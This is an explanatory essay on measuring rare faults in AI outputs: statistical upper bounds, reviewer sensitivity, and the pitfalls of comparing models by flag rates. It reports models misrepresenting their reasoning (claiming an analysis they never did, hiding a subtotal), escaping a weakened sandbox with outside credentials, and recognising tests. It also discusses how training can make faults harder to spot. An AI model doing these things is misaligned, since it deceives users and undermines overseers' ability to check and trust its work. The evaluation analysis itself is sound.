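A review may find no cases at all of a serious fault, such as advising someone to lie on a grant application. This doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the fault occurs in a share *p* of outputs, the chance that 1,000 independent outputs contain none is (1 − *p*)^1,000. At a rate of 0.3% that chance is about 5%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper limit. If reviewers catch only half of the cases, the limit doubles to 0.6%. In general:

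> upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ (number of outputs × sensitivity)

For a model that gives a million answers a day, 0.3% would be 3,000 answers a day. A team would need to review about 30,000 outputs to bring the limit down to 0.01% if its reviewers catch every case, or about 60,000 if they catch half. If the true rate is 0.01%, a review of 1,000 outputs has about a 10% chance of including at least one case.

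The formula holds only if no real case was dismissed by mistake. Five juniors would raise about 225 false alarms on the 1,000 invented answers, so somebody has to check the flags before the team can say there were no cases. If the checker rejects some real cases, the sensitivity in the formula should be lower.

It also requires independent outputs. Suppose the team asked only 20 questions and collected 50 answers to each. If the model always handles a given question the same way, the 1,000 answers amount to only 20 independent tests, and the upper limit is about 14% of questions.

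Seeing a behaviour once gives little more information about its true rate than never seeing it. If the partner that caught Fable 5.1 reading outside files had run 3,000 trials, the 95% range for the true rate would be from about one in 120,000 to one in 540. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare for any practical number of tests to measure well, and regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural testing.

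A team can learn more by creating situations in which the behaviour is likely, as Anthropic did with the login page. This shows what the model can do in those situations, but to estimate how often it does so in real use, the team also needs to know how often the situations arise. If one real task in 10,000 had a login page and no password, and the model always guessed the password, it would guess in 0.01% of tasks.

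### Faults that a single answer hides

Deception is hard to flag because a successful deception looks like a good answer. During training, Opus 5 had to solve a puzzle about folding a flat shape into a cube. In its reasoning, which users would not normally see, it decided to "go with B" because it could not make out the shape clearly. In its answer, it then claimed that only one option kept the diagonal lines in the right position, though it had never done that analysis. A reviewer who knew the solution could tell whether B was right, but not from the answer that it was a guess.

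Anthropic found another case in a multiple-choice accounting question. The model calculated 3,300, which wasn't an option. It chose 3,600 and left out a subtotal that would have exposed the inconsistency. Giving reviewers the model's reasoning would reveal both cases, but this won't always work. Mythos 5.1 could control what appeared in its reasoning better than most earlier Claude models could. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that reasoning may become harder to monitor in future.

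Other faults show up only when conversations are compared. Suppose the invented model advises 90% of applicants with English-sounding names to apply for a grant, but only 70% of equally qualified applicants with foreign-sounding names. Each answer might be defensible because the rules leave room for judgement, so reviewers who read one conversation at a time would have nothing to flag. The team could find the problem by sending the same 100 questions under both kinds of name and comparing the advice, since a 20-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

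Danger can also build up across one person's conversations. OpenAI says that someone may show subtle signs of harmful intent in one conversation and make an ordinary-looking request in another. A reviewer who saw only the request would not flag a helpful answer to it. In serious cases, the company now gives ChatGPT short summaries of earlier warning signs, and reviewers would need the same information to judge its responses.

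Persuasive wording can make reviewers miss an obvious fault. If the heating-grant answer ended with "That's everything you need to apply on time", some reviewers would stop looking for a missing deadline. Suppose a new version of the invented model writes in this confident style but still makes 100 serious faults in 1,000 answers. Juniors now catch 35% of the faults instead of 50%, and wrongly flag 3% of the sound answers instead of 5%. Their flag rate falls from 9.5% to 6.2%.

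Correcting the flag rate with the juniors' old error rates moves it further from the true fault rate, which is still 10%. The corrected figure is (0.062 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.45, or 2.7%. To avoid this, the team should measure sensitivity again with seeded outputs written in the new style.

The problem could become serious if a developer trains a model to receive fewer flags. The model would be rewarded for removing a fault or for making it harder to notice, which may be easier. Perhaps for this reason, Sheahan stresses that OpenAI uses changes in users' moods to find conversations worth examining, and does not treat good moods as a goal.

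### Comparing models instead

Developers often reply that they don't need an absolute rate, because they only want to know whether a new model is better than the old one. Anthropic takes this view of its own automated tests, whose scores it considers valuable mainly for comparing models. The reply is a good one. If the same reviewers judge both models' answers to the same questions, and make errors at the same rates for both, then:

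> difference in flag rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in true fault rates

The model with fewer faults will also have fewer flags on average, as long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. The team doesn't need to know either value. The questions can also be harder than usual, provided that the model that does better on hard questions also does better on ordinary ones.

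Estimating the size of an improvement from flag rates requires stronger assumptions than estimating its direction. Halving the invented model's faults lowers the juniors' flag rate by less than a quarter, because their false alarms remain. If OpenAI's clinicians were equally strict with both models, the falls they found may understate the real improvement on those conversations for the same reason.

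Comparing two models by flag rate fails if one model's faults are harder to see. Suppose the persuasive new version makes 150 serious faults in 1,000 answers instead of 100, and junior reviewers catch only 25% of them and wrongly flag 3% of its sound answers. Its flag rate is 0.15 × 25% + 0.85 × 3%, or 6.3%. It would look a third better than the old version despite having 50% more faults. Using the same reviewers and questions doesn't help, because the new version's wording changes how well reviewers can judge its answers.

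The choice of questions can also favour one model. Suppose two models each give faulty answers to 10% of questions, but not to the same ones. If the team builds its test from questions that the old model gets wrong, the old model fails every time. The new model might fail only 10% of the time, which would look like a 90% reduction in faults even though it is no better overall. OpenAI built its automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which may explain some of the jump from 27% to 92%. Choosing questions without looking at either model's answers would avoid this problem.

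A test made up only of hard questions can rank two models in the wrong order. If an old model fails on 20% of hard questions and 1% of ordinary ones, and a new model fails on 10% and 3%, the new model does better on the test. But if 5% of real questions are hard, the old model fails on about 2.0% of real questions and the new one on about 3.4%.

A model may behave differently because it recognises a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 situations with a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of situations, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These figures don't estimate how often the models would escape in normal use, but the fall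 from 39% to 3.1% looks like clear progress.

However, Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also said that they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic considers their behaviour in real use harder to predict as a result. Better recognition of tests could therefore explain some of the fall, though it may not explain all of such a large drop. Comparing situations where the model voiced suspicion with those where it did not would be a useful but imperfect check, because a model can suspect a test without saying so.
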